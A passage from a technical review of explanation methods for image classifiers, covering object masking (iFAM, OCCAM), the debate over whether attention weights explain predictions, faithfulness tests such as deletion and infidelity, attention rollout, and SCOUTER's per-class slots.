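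The team also applied the mask at different depths of the convolutional network. In the smallest version, accuracy was 77.2 percent with the mask after the last stage, 81.2 percent one stage earlier, and 88.0 percent on the image itself. This pattern fits the receptive-field explanation, since earlier layers combine information from smaller areas. In the largest version, moving the mask back by one stage made almost no difference (79.4 and 79.7 percent), but masking the image still raised accuracy to 88.2 percent.

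### A two-stage model

Early masking needs a mask before the main encoder runs, but finding the object may require context. A pale shape among bamboo stems is easier to identify as a bird if the network can compare it with the rest of the picture. Aniraj and colleagues later addressed this with a two-stage model called iFAM ("inherently faithful attention maps").

The first stage, the selector, processes the full image and assigns each patch to the background or to one of several parts, such as a bird's head or wing. It learns these parts from class labels alone, with extra loss terms that encourage each part to be coherent and to mean the same thing across images. The model then turns the soft assignments into yes-or-no decisions and merges the parts into a single mask, in which sᵢ is 1 if patch i belongs to the object and 0 otherwise.

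The second stage, the predictor, is a vision transformer that classifies the image from the selected patches. It uses the standard attention formula with one added term:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√D + M)V

Mᵢⱼ = −∞ if sᵢ = 0 or sⱼ = 0, and Mᵢⱼ = 0 otherwise

Softmax takes the exponential of each score, and the exponential of −∞ is exactly zero. For example, three patches with scores of 2, 1 and 0 normally receive weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the third patch is outside the mask, its score becomes −∞ and the weights become 0.73, 0.27 and 0. The model applies M in every layer, so background information cannot reach the bird's patches indirectly either.

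Yes-or-no decisions make the selector difficult to train, because a small change in the selector usually leaves the mask unchanged and so gives no gradient. The model therefore uses the hard mask to compute its prediction but the soft assignments to compute the gradient, which lets classification errors improve the selector.

In iFAM, the mask shows exactly which patches the predictor could use, which a slot attention map does not. But the mask doesn't show which of the selected patches mattered most, and the selector's choice of patches depends on the whole image.

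### Waterbirds and ImageNet-9

On Waterbirds, the usual measure is accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the model does worst. With the true bird outlines as masks, early masking scored 97.2 percent and late masking 84.0 percent. iFAM, which locates the birds without being given their outlines, scored 97.0 percent.

Leakage may not explain the whole difference between early and late masking. DINOv2 trained on the task without any mask beat all the earlier methods for reducing background bias, the best of which scored 90.6 percent. Late masking with true outlines did worse than this unmasked model, so other training details probably contributed to its low score.

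ImageNet-9 tests the same weakness on nine broad categories, such as dogs and birds. Its test images show objects cut out and pasted onto backgrounds from either another image of the same category or an image of a random category. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between these two sets. A classifier that did not use the background would have a gap close to zero.

| Model | Original images | Same-category background | Random background | Gap |
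|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDiscoFormer, late masking | 98.4 | 93.9 | 88.6 | 5.3 |
| iFAM, early masking | 97.5 | 93.5 | 91.1 | 2.4 |

iFAM uses the part-finding model PDiscoFormer as its selector, so comparing the two nearly isolates the effect of the second stage. Early masking cut the gap by more than half. It also lowered the score by about one point on the original images, where backgrounds usually give useful hints. The remaining gap of 2.4 points may come from masks that include some background.

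Further experiments help separate the two routes of leakage. On the task with 200 bird species, iFAM scored 86.1 percent on misleading backgrounds, compared with 85.7 percent when soft masks replaced its hard ones and 76.0 percent without its second stage. On MetaShift, where training photographs mostly show cats indoors and dogs outdoors, the worst-group scores for the same three versions were 88.6, 86.3 and 75.5 percent.

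In these models, features computed from the whole image were a much bigger problem than soft weights. Soft weights could matter more in Slot Attention, because it can spread a plain background evenly over all its slots, whereas iFAM's training pushes its soft assignments close to zero or one.

With hard masks, users can also correct the model by hand. When iFAM used eight parts on MetaShift, its worst-group accuracy was only 78.8 percent, and one part consistently covered indoor furnishings. Leaving that part out at test time raised accuracy to 81.7 percent. The same procedure raised PDiscoFormer's accuracy by only 1.3 points, as one would expect if the furnishings had already influenced the features of the remaining parts.

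### Segmenting first

Rubinstein and colleagues take early masking a step further and question whether slots are needed to separate objects at all. Their method, OCCAM, works on the pixels:

1. A segmentation model outlines everything in the image.
2. For each outline, the method fills the rest of the image with grey, crops the picture to the object and enlarges it.
3. An image encoder processes each of these pictures separately.
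4. The method picks the picture most likely to show the main object and classifies it.

The outlines can come from a slot model or from a dedicated segmentation model. The team compared them on Movi-E, a set of rendered scenes with 11 to 23 scanned objects each. The slot model FT-DINOSAUR had an mBO of 29.9, while the segmentation models HQES and SAM scored 63.8 and 69.7, although only FT-DINOSAUR had trained on images from this dataset. But the segmentation models had the advantage of learning from outlined images, about 151,000 for HQES and 11 million for SAM, whereas slot models learn without outlines.

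Better outlines also led to better classification. ImageNet-D contains generated pictures of objects in unlikely places, such as plates in a swimming pool. With the same type of image encoder, OCCAM scored 71.5 percent on these pictures using FT-DINOSAUR's masks and 78.5 percent using HQES's. OCCAM used only the slots' outlines, not the slot vectors.

Both ImageNet-D figures depend on the true label, because OCCAM picked the main object by trying every mask and keeping the one that gave the correct class the highest probability. Rubinstein and colleagues state that they use the label to find out how well the method could work if it always chose the right object, and they do not propose choosing masks this way in practice.

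A selection rule tested for comparison needs no label. It runs five classifiers on each masked picture and keeps the picture with the most certain predictions on average. The next table shows results for the image encoder CLIP. The Waterbirds row gives worst-group accuracy, and the ImageNet-9 row uses random backgrounds.

| Test | No mask | Slot masks, no label | Slot masks, true label | HQES masks, no label | HQES masks, true label |
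|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 83.6 | 83.8 | 92.1 | 86.8 | 96.0 |
| ImageNet-9 | 91.9 | 84.0 | 93.8 | 88.6 | 95.2 |
| ImageNet-D | 17.6 | 52.4 | 57.7 | 60.4 | 68.0 |

Without the label, masking still helped a lot on ImageNet-D, but it made CLIP worse on ImageNet-9. When the rule picks the wrong region, the encoder receives no information about the object and has little chance of naming it. A classifier that receives the full image can't fail in this way.

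Selecting by the true label could also inflate the results. A patch of water might give "waterbird" a higher probability than the bird does, so the method would get the right answer from the background. In a sample of 100 Waterbirds images, this rule picked something other than the bird only five times. Accuracy was 96.7 percent with true outlines and 96.0 percent with selection by label. The label therefore seems to help mainly by finding the bird.

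The same experiments also tested marking the object without removing the rest of the image, by giving AlphaCLIP the full image plus the mask as an extra channel. On Waterbirds, with HQES masks and selection by label, this scored 89.1 percent, compared with 96.0 percent for the grey fill. The two encoders are not identical, but the difference is consistent with the background having some influence when its pixels remain available.

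### The costs of early masking

Removing the background can make an object unrecognisable, especially if it is small. A distant frisbee may be only a pale oval that a viewer recognises because a dog is jumping towards it. When only the object was visible, encoders in the Keyhole Aperture Probe matched a frisbee to a cake, a pair of scissors to a mobile phone and a toaster to a remote control.

Meivar and Avidan divided the objects into three groups by size. Averaged over the ten encoders, retention was 20 percent for the smallest third, 42 percent for the middle third and 80 percent for the largest. Small objects depend more on context because they cover few patches and show little detail. The grey fill probably lowers their retention further, since they have more grey around them relative to their size and their features pick up some of it.

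Some of this loss of accuracy comes from using encoders that were not trained on masked images. In the 2023 bird study, a frozen ConvNeXt with a classifier trained on ordinary photographs scored 88.0 percent on ordinary test photographs and 77.5 percent on masked ones. Training the classifier on masked images raised accuracy on masked test images to 85.7 percent, and training the encoder as well raised it to 90.3 percent. But birds fill a fair part of the frame in that dataset, so the result may not hold for small objects such as a distant frisbee.

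Meivar and Avidan kept the full image and trained a small add-on to the encoder so that the encoder's output for a tightly masked object stayed close to its output for the same object with more context. Retention rose from 60.2 to 64.1 percent for one vision transformer and from 27.8 to 43.6 percent for the encoder that had depended most on context. Accuracy on full images stayed the same or improved. The add-on reduces leakage but, unlike early masking, does not guarantee which pixels influenced the result.

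Context can also be legitimate evidence. The probe measures whether features depend on the surroundings, not whether that dependence is a mistake. A system identifying a blurred bird on the open sea would be right to use the sea as evidence, and early masking would prevent that.

A less obvious problem arises when the model learns its own masks. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, showed that a selector and a predictor trained together can encode the prediction in which pixels are selected. For example, the selector could examine the full image, detect forest and keep a patch in the top left corner for "landbird", or detect water and keep one in the bottom right for "waterbird". The predictor would only have to learn which corner goes with which class. Early masking would still guarantee that the predictor received no other pixels, but the selected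 pixels would not be the evidence for the decision.

More realistic masks could carry the same kind of signal in their shape. A selector might include the bird's legs when the background is water and omit them when it is forest. Both masks would look reasonable to a viewer, but the presence or absence of the legs would still give the predictor information about the background.

Jethani and colleagues developed a check called EVAL-X, which evaluates a selection with a separate predictor trained to estimate the label from any subset of the input. Because this predictor was not trained alongside the selector, it could not have learned the selector's code. If it cannot identify the bird from the selected pixels, the original predictor's high accuracy must have come from something other than what those pixels show.

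iFAM is exposed to this risk because its two stages train together. Its extra loss terms are meant to prevent it by pushing the selector towards coherent parts that recur across images. When Aniraj and colleagues removed these terms and used a single foreground region, accuracy on misleading backgrounds fell to 80.2 percent on the bird task, compared with 86.1 percent for the four-part model. The terms clearly help with backgrounds, but a robustness test of this kind cannot rule out that the mask's shape still carries some information about the class. OCCAM largely avoids the problem when it uses HQES, because HQES learned to draw outlines separately from the classifier that later reads them.

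## Whether attention weights explain predictions

Early masking controls which pixels a classifier can use, but does not show which of them determined the answer. Slots have the same limitation. Even if a slot held one object and nothing from outside its map, the classifier could ignore that slot or combine it with others in a way that no viewer could guess from the maps. The argument for slot attention maps therefore needs its third premise, that the decision depends on the slots in a way that people can understand.

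Since 2019, researchers have argued over whether attention weights in general explain a network's output. Most of the dispute concerns text, where attention gives each word a weight. The main experiments did not use slots, but some of the arguments apply to Slot Attention too.

### Different weights, same prediction

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested two conditions that should hold if attention weights explain predictions. The weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should produce a different prediction.

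In the main setup, a recurrent network reads a text in both directions and produces one vector per word. The network carries information along as it reads, so each vector can reflect the whole text. An attention layer averages the vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. The tasks included judging film reviews, diagnosing patients from hospital notes and answering questions about news articles.

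Jain and Wallace measured each word's importance in two other ways. The gradient is how much the output changes when the word's input changes slightly, with the attention weights held fixed. Leave-one-out is how much the output changes when the word is removed. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the fraction of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the fraction they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated rankings score about 0.

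The table shows average agreement with the attention weights. The last column is for a simpler encoder that processes each word separately.

| Task | Recurrent encoder, gradient | Recurrent encoder, leave-one-out | Simple encoder, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, negative | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Sports posts, baseball | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Hospital notes, no diabetes | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
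| Questions about news articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

Agreement was modest at best with the recurrent encoder and much better with the simple encoder. Jain and Wallace suspect this is because the recurrent encoder mixes information across words. A heat map shows a weight on one word, but the weight applies to a vector that may also describe many other words. Patches in a vision transformer have the same problem.

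For the second test, they kept the encoder's vectors and changed only the attention weights. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference, even when one word had originally received most of the attention. They then searched for the most different weights that would leave the prediction almost unchanged:

maximise JSD(α, α′) subject to |ŷ(α) − ŷ(α′)| ≤ 0.01

Here α and α′ are the original and altered weights, ŷ is the predicted probability, and JSD is a distance that runs from 0 for identical weights to 0.69 for weights with no overlap. For many texts, the search found weights close to the maximum distance. In one negative film review, the original attention highlighted the word "waste" and the altered attention highlighted "was", yet the model gave the review a 1 percent chance of being positive with both sets of weights.

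Changing the attention weights can leave a prediction the same if the encoder has already put the information behind it into every word's vector, because any average of the vectors then contains that information. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a review of the dispute, cites later work that supports this account, in which all the words had roughly the same influence on the prediction. The main exception in the 2019 experiments was patients whom the model diagnosed with diabetes. Changing the weights changed those predictions, probably because a few words in the notes were decisive.

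Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients and leave-one-out are not definitive measures of importance either, and that many irrelevant words can lower τ. But this noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, which exceeded attention's agreement with leave-one-out by more than 0.2 on average.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set the largest attention weight to zero and rescaled the rest. The decision stayed the same in the vast majority of cases. This is only weak evidence against attention as an explanation, since a review may contain several words that are each enough to produce the same decision. The same study has stronger evidence, which Bibal and colleagues highlight. Removing the items with the highest attention weights changed the decision less often than removing those ranked highest by gradient-based methods.

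### The reply and its four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the altered weights. A trained part of the network computes the attention weights, and the rest of the network was trained together with that part. Jain and Wallace replaced the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second possible explanation does not make the first one false.

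Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them on the same type of recurrent model. One test gives every word the same weight, to check whether the task needs attention at all. On two sets of news texts, this barely lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against misses), from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. They concluded that these datasets could not be used to decide whether attention explains predictions, since attention cannot explain much in a model that does not need it. On the diabetes task, F1 fell further, from 0.775 to 0.706.

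To measure how much the weights vary between ordinary training runs, the team also trained eight models that differed only in their random seeds. The weights stayed similar for short film-review sentences but varied widely for patients without diabetes. This variation makes the altered weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients less remarkable.

Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether trained attention weights identify useful words by copying them into a simpler model that processes each word separately. The table shows this model's F1 score with weights from different sources.

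| Origin of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Copied from the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Copied from an adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple model performed better with the copied weights than with the weights it learned itself, so the copied weights contained information about which words matter for the task.

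The adversarial model in the last row comes from the remaining test. Instead of altering weights one text at a time, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model to imitate the first one's predictions with different attention. Its loss was

distance between predictions − λ · distance between attention weights

where λ sets how strongly training pushes the weights apart. On all four datasets, they found models with very different attention (an average JSD above 0.4) whose predictions differed from the original by only 0.014 to 0.036. But adversarial weights, taken from models trained with a somewhat stronger push in most cases, made poor guides for the simple model on three of the four datasets.

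The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that models with nearly the same predictions can have very different attention, and they warned against treating attention as the only faithful explanation of a decision. They also showed that trained attention is not arbitrary. However, the copying test shows only that the weights are useful to another model, not that the original model relied on the highlighted words.

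### Saliency methods as an alternative

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why anyone would use attention for this purpose. Most papers in the dispute wanted to know which inputs mattered most to a prediction, and researchers had already designed saliency methods to answer that question. One of the simplest multiplies each input by its gradient:

saliency of input i = (gradient of the class score with respect to xᵢ) · xᵢ

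Gradients are multiplied by inputs because a gradient alone measures only how the output would respond to a change. Suppose the score is 3x₁ + 0.1x₂, with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 10. The gradient is larger for x₁, but x₁ contributes nothing to the score, while x₂ contributes 1. Some other saliency methods erase inputs one at a time. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs of each layer.

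Most of these methods cover the whole computation from input to output, while attention weights describe one step, which may come after the encoder has mixed the inputs. Attention takes slightly less computation, but a gradient needs only one extra backward pass through the network. Bastings and Filippova therefore saw no good reason to use attention to find the most important inputs, although they accepted that it could serve other purposes.

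Their argument applies directly to slots. The gradient of a slot classifier's output with respect to the pixels passes through the classifier, the slots and the encoder, so it can show that the forest influenced the gull's slot even when the slot's map does not. The map is still the better record of how the module grouped the patches.

Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that saliency methods have faults too. Some give unreliable results, and a list of importance scores explains a decision only in a narrow sense. Such a list could give high scores to both a gull and the water without showing that the classifier needed the two together.

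### Whether the explanations help people

Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested whether heat maps help people understand an image classifier. They divided 180 people with no background in the field into nine groups and showed them all bird photographs along with a convolutional network's predictions. One group received no explanations, and each of the others received a different kind. The participants then judged which images the network would classify correctly.

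People who received heat maps did not do significantly better than those who received no explanation. Two other kinds of explanation helped. One scored how much a named concept, such as stripes, mattered to a class, and the other showed what change to the image would have led to a different answer. Participants rated the usefulness of the heat maps between 1.5 and 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9, and rated the other two above 7.

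The title is too strong for the study's evidence about attention weights, because the network had none. Akula and Zhu use "attention" for any method that highlights image regions, and their five heat maps came from gradients, feature maps, relevance propagation and image perturbation. The study also did not measure whether the maps were faithful. It does suggest that showing people which image regions a network relied on may not help them predict when the network will be wrong, which is a problem for slot maps too.

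### Which objections apply to slots

Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights but kept the encoder's vectors fixed. The same experiment on a slot model would generally change the slots, because the attention map determines what goes into them. In this respect, a slot's map is more closely tied to the slot than a saliency map made afterwards would be.

In principle, different attention maps can produce the same slot averages. For example, if two patches have identical value vectors, swapping their shares in every slot leaves the averages unchanged. More generally, suppose a slot averages 196 patches whose value vectors have 64 numbers each. Keeping the average and the total weight fixed imposes only 65 conditions on the 196 weights, so there are at least 131 independent ways to change the weights slightly without changing the average. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection would apply here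 too, since a trained module might never produce the altered weights.

The larger problem is that a classifier can give the same output for different slots, just as the text models gave the same prediction for different averages. If the gull's slot and the forest's slot each contain enough information to support "landbird", changing one map might not change the answer. The maps also do not show what the value vectors contain or how the classifier uses them.

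Testing whether attention weights correlate with gradients is harder to apply to Slot Attention, because a slot attention map divides the image among the slots rather than ranking its regions by importance. Low agreement between one map and the gradients would therefore be unsurprising.

The need for attention also differs between tasks. Bibal and colleagues report that in text classifiers that take a single text, attention acts much like a gate and its weights do not explain the model's reasoning. In translation, however, equal weights substantially reduce performance. Slots need unequal weights too, because with equal weights every slot would receive the same average. But a classifier that names the main subject of a photograph may not need separate slots, and testing it with equal weights would show whether it does.

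### Deletion and insertion

The deletion test applies the idea of erasing important words to images. It needs a map that ranks the parts of the image, and works as follows:

1. Record the probability that the classifier gives to the predicted class.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels or patches with a neutral fill.
3. Run the classifier again and record the new probability.
4. Continue down the ranking until nothing of the image remains.
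5. Compute the area under the resulting curve.

If a map is faithful, removing the regions it ranks highest should make the probability fall quickly, so a smaller area under the probability curve is better. Suppose a classifier gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.9. Removing the image one quarter at a time, in the order the map ranks them, lowers this to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, while a random order gives 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The areas are 0.30 for the map and 0.55 for the random order, so the map did better than chance.

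The insertion test works in reverse, starting from a blank or blurred image and restoring the highest-ranked parts first, so a larger area under the curve is better. The two tests can disagree. In *AgroVisNet* (2026), which identifies crop diseases from photographs, removing a small region from an image dominated by a single leaf leaves plenty of evidence behind, so the paper treats insertion as the more informative test for such images.

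Both tests need a baseline. *EvalAttAI* (2023) judges a map by whether removing pixels in the order the map ranks them lowers accuracy much faster than removing them in random order. Random order is too weak a baseline for maps that outline objects, because removing any part of the object is likely to hurt the prediction more than removing background.

*CanopyFormer* (2026) used a stricter control on a network that marks forest in satellite images. One version of the network had extra training to focus its attention on forest, which raised a measure of the match between attention and forest 22-fold. The deletion test compared removing patches in order of attention with removing forest patches first. Neither version's attention ranked patches by how much the prediction depended on them, and the paper describes the 22-fold improvement as "a gain in alignment, not faithfulness". In the version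 without the extra training, attention was close to random.

Slot maps need the same control because models learn them by grouping patches, often into objects. If the gull's slot map beat a random order in a deletion test, that would show only that the gull mattered more than an average piece of the picture. To support its ranking of patches within the gull, the map would have to beat an order that removed the gull's patches first without using the map's values.

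### Infidelity, sensitivity and randomised weights

Infidelity is stricter than deletion because it checks the size of each importance score as well as the order. In a version that removes patches, it is the average over random sets of patches S of

(Σᵢ φᵢ − [f(x) − f(x without S)])²

where φᵢ is the importance of patch i, the sum covers the patches in S, and f is the classifier's output. If a map assigns 0.6 to a gull but removing the gull lowers the output by only 0.2, the squared error for that set is 0.16. A slot's attention share cannot fairly take this test without conversion, because a share of 0.6 is not a prediction that the output will fall by 0.6.

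Sensitivity measures how much a map changes when the image changes slightly. The usual version, max-sensitivity, takes the largest change found among small perturbations δ:

max over δ of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖ / ‖φ(x)‖

Low sensitivity is desirable, but it does not make a map faithful, since a map that never changed would score 0, the best possible score. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 explanation methods on eight image networks. One was attention rollout, which multiplies a vision transformer's attention weights across layers to estimate how much each patch contributes to the final vector. On a standard transformer, rollout had the lowest max-sensitivity of any method, 0.09, but its maps were nearly flat. The brightest point fell inside a box around the object in 64 percent of images, barely above the 61 percent for a random point.

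Some papers nevertheless use "faithful" for this kind of stability. Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, reproduced a method that protects attention maps from small, deliberate changes to an image by adding noise to the image and then removing it. Their results broadly matched the original ones. But they point out that the original definition of a "faithful" transformer requires only that its highest-ranked regions and its predictions stay similar when the image changes slightly.

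The randomised-weights check tests whether a map depends on what the network learned. It replaces trained weights with random ones, usually working backwards from the output. If the map hardly changes, it may reflect edges in the image more than the network's training. In *AgroVisNet*, randomising the classifier and the last stage of the encoder turned sharply localised maps into nearly uniform ones, so those maps passed the check.

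If the classifier comes after the slots, randomising it leaves the slot attention map unchanged, even though the prediction may become meaningless. Randomising the encoder or the attention matrices would change the map. The map therefore depends on how the network learned to group patches, but not on how the classifier learned to use the groups.

### Unnatural images, fills and patch size

Deletion tests have the same problem that the grey fill caused in the Keyhole Aperture Probe. *EvalAttAI* warns that networks do not learn to interpret missing pixels, so a fall in probability may come from the fill rather than the loss of the patch.

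In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (September 2026) measured how much the choice of fill for removed patches matters. Their classifier labelled breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They removed patches by replacing them with black, white or the darkest value in the scan, or by attention masking, which prevented the transformer from using them, much as iFAM does with its background patches.

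The next table gives deletion scores for four methods that use gradients for a chosen class. Lower is better.

| Order of removal | Black | Darkest value in scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
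| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |

With black patches, all the methods appeared to do about as well as a random order. The black value was far outside the range of the scans, so it probably disrupted the classifier wherever it appeared. With attention masking, the same maps clearly beat the random order, and the best two did noticeably better than the rest. Someone who used only black patches could have concluded that none of the explanations worked.

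The best two methods also swapped ranks when the fill changed, but their scores were so close that this is weak evidence. The study covered one task, with 116 test scans and a classifier that was right 57 percent of the time. Its general finding about extreme fills is more reliable than its ranking of the methods.

Attention masking avoids the artificial patch, but the classifier still works with an incomplete image. In a slot model, it also matters whether the removal happens before or after encoding, for the same reason that early and late masking gave different results.

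Patch size limits what a test can detect. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), each cell of the map covers 16 by 16 pixels, which is small enough to locate a hand but too large to separate the edges of individual fingers. *CanopyFormer* removed squares of 32 by 32 pixels. Large squares can remove important and unimportant details together, while small ones may leave enough nearby evidence for the classifier to make the same prediction. Deletion scores from different patch sizes are therefore hard to compare.

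Some tests may not detect differences between methods. Nishankar and colleagues also used faithfulness correlation, which compares the importance of random sets of pixels with the change in output when those pixels are changed. The average scores all fell between −0.07 and 0.09, and the differences between methods were not statistically significant (p = 0.57). Each set contained 224 pixels out of about 50,000, so the changes may have been too small to affect the output much. The team notes that other settings could give different results.

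### Results for vision transformers

Recent studies have applied these tests to self-attention in vision transformers. Attention rollout is the usual way to turn its many layers of weights into one map. If Aₗ holds the attention weights of layer l, averaged over the parallel attention units called heads, rollout computes

Rₗ = ½(Aₗ + I) Rₗ₋₁

starting from R₀ = I. The identity matrix I stands for the part of each vector that bypasses the attention step. The final map comes from the row for the vector that the classifier reads. Rollout ignores the value vectors and the classifier, as a slot attention map does, so it gives the same map whichever class a viewer asks about.

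In *What Helps—and What Hurts* (March 2026), Su and Luo compared rollout with methods that use information about the chosen class. They removed an image's 196 patches one at a time by setting them to zero, once from most to least important and once in reverse. Their score is the area under the reverse curve minus the area under the forward one, so higher is better. The VOC and COCO images contained objects from two classes.

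| Method | ImageNet | VOC, two classes | COCO, two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| AG-CAM | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| BiCAM | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

Rollout came last on all three datasets, and its disadvantage was much larger in images with two classes, as one would expect of a map that cannot separate evidence for a dog from evidence for a sheep. Setting patches to zero is another artificial fill. Su and Luo also developed BiCAM, the top method, but the gap between rollout and relevance propagation on VOC is large, and they developed neither of those methods.

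In the breast MRI study, attention compared better with gradient-based maps once Poolpol and colleagues averaged those maps over all three classes, which removed their advantage of knowing the class. Under attention masking, the averaged maps had deletion scores from 0.403 to 0.475, where lower is better. Rollout scored 0.413 and the last layer's attention 0.407, compared with 0.512 for a random order. Attention therefore contained information about which patches mattered, though less than the best class-specific maps, which scored 0.336.

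Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, defend attention maps on the condition that someone filters them first. Their method, RFEM, multiplies the weights across layers separately for each head, because averaging the heads can blur a strong signal from one of them. In each head's map, it keeps only values well above that map's average:

keep a value if it is at least μ + Kσ

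where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the map and K sets how strict the filter is. The method then combines the filtered maps, giving more influence to heads with a higher peak. A second version, RFEM-Class, first multiplies the attention weights by their gradients for the chosen class.

On photographs of Mexican buildings, filtering lowered the deletion score from rollout's 0.345 to 0.323, and adding gradients lowered it to 0.282. AttnLRP, a recent form of relevance propagation, scored 0.315. On ImageNet, in a test that compares the two orders of removal, AttnLRP ranked first at 8.69, ahead of RFEM-Class at 8.33 and RFEM at 8.05. Filtering seems to help, but much of the improvement on the building photographs came from the gradients, which describe how the output depends on the attention weights. The results therefore support using attention as one part of an explanation more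 than using the weights alone.

Ayyar and colleagues also argue that maps should match where people look, and their filtered maps did so better than rollout, which is evidence that the filtered maps are plausible but not that they are faithful.

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) does not show that rollout would beat another explanation method on the same network, because it changed the network along with the method. A small vision transformer explained by rollout had less than half the deletion score of either family of convolutional networks, and the classifier's confidence was near chance after 40 percent of the pixels had been removed. A low deletion score would suggest that rollout found the pixels that mattered, but the transformer may also lose confidence faster than the convolutional networks when pixels are removed.

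### Tests on object slots

All these results concern self-attention or convolutional features, and they do not transfer directly to Slot Attention. Rollout combines weights from many layers in which patches exchange information, while a slot's map comes from a single step that assigns patches to slots. No published deletion test appears to rank patches by the attention maps of object slots and measure the effect on a classifier. The SCOUTER paper reports some of these tests, but on class slots.

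Such a test would first have to combine several maps into one ranking of patches. Adding the maps gives every patch the same total, so each map would have to be weighted by its slot's influence on the output, which the maps alone do not show. Singh and colleagues estimated this influence from small changes to the slots and found that the most influential slots often did not cover the objects in question.

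A slot classifier's accuracy does not show whether its attention weights explain its predictions. Behrad, Tuytelaars and Wagemans (2026), in *Learning visual representations for compositional analysis of artworks and photographs*, passed seven slots from FT-DINOSAUR to a graph attention network, which uses attention to combine information from different slots. The system sorts photographs into 24 types of composition with an F1 of 80.35 percent, compared with 72.25 percent for a classifier that used frozen DINOv2 features.

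The slots evidently held useful information about composition, but this comparison does not show which slots or image regions a prediction depended on. The graph network's attention may not show this either. When Behrad and colleagues trained the same design to score the composition of paintings, the network spread its attention almost evenly over the connections between slots.

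## Classifiers that give each category its own slot

In the composition classifier of Behrad and colleagues, a second network combined the slots before making a prediction, so the attention maps could not show how much each slot contributed. Li, Wang and colleagues (2020) left out that step in *SCOUTER*. Their classifier has a slot for every category, and a category's score is the sum of what its slot gathers from the image. They argue that the attention map is a better explanation than a heat map computed from gradients, because the classifier uses the attention map to make its decision. If they are right, the third premise, that people can read how the decision depends on the slots, holds by design.

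### From the image to a class score

SCOUTER replaces the last layer of an ordinary image classifier. That layer multiplies the image's features by a separate list of trained weights for each category, and the weights are hard to interpret. The replacement works as follows:

1. An encoder turns the image into a grid of feature vectors. A small trained layer shortens each vector to 64 numbers and sets any negative ones to zero.
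2. Each category has a slot with its own learned starting vector.
3. The network compares every slot with every patch and converts each comparison into an attention value between 0 and 1.
4. For each slot, it multiplies the patches' feature vectors by the slot's attention values and adds up the results.
5. A gated unit updates the slots, and the network repeats the comparison, for three rounds in all.
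6. The network adds up the 64 numbers in each slot's last sum to get the category's score. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

Because the last two operations are plain sums, the score has a simple form:

score of class j = Σᵢ Aᵢⱼ sᵢ

Here Aᵢⱼ is the attention of class j's slot to patch i in the last round, and the patch's strength, sᵢ, is the sum of the 64 numbers in its feature vector. Each patch has the same strength for every class.

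The score comes from the last sum, not from the updated slot, so it can't include anything carried over from earlier rounds, as an ordinary slot can. Earlier rounds affect the score only by changing where the slot attends at the end, and that effect seems small. When Li and colleagues replaced the gated unit with an average, accuracy on 100 ImageNet categories fell only from 79.9 to 79.6 percent.

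SCOUTER also uses a sum where Slot Attention uses an average, so a slot can raise its category's score by attending to more of the image. In some cases, the slots did spread over broad areas. Li and colleagues therefore added an area penalty to the training loss:

loss = classification loss + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ

The penalty adds up all the attention values, and λ sets how much they cost. A larger λ produces smaller maps.

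The standard design uses one slot per category, but some classifiers use more. The training commands released with *SCOUTER* use one slot per category for ImageNet and up to five for a set of bird photographs. A bird species with several slots has several maps, and a reader would need all of them to explain its score.

### Slots without competition

In step 3, SCOUTER uses a sigmoid instead of the softmax across slots:

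σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The sigmoid treats each pair of slot and patch separately, so one slot's attention no longer reduces another's. If a patch has scores of 10 and 5 for two slots, the softmax divides it between them in the same way as if the scores were −5 and −10. The sigmoid gives about 1.00 and 0.99 in the first case and 0.007 and 0.00005 in the second, so a patch that matches neither slot is dark in both maps.

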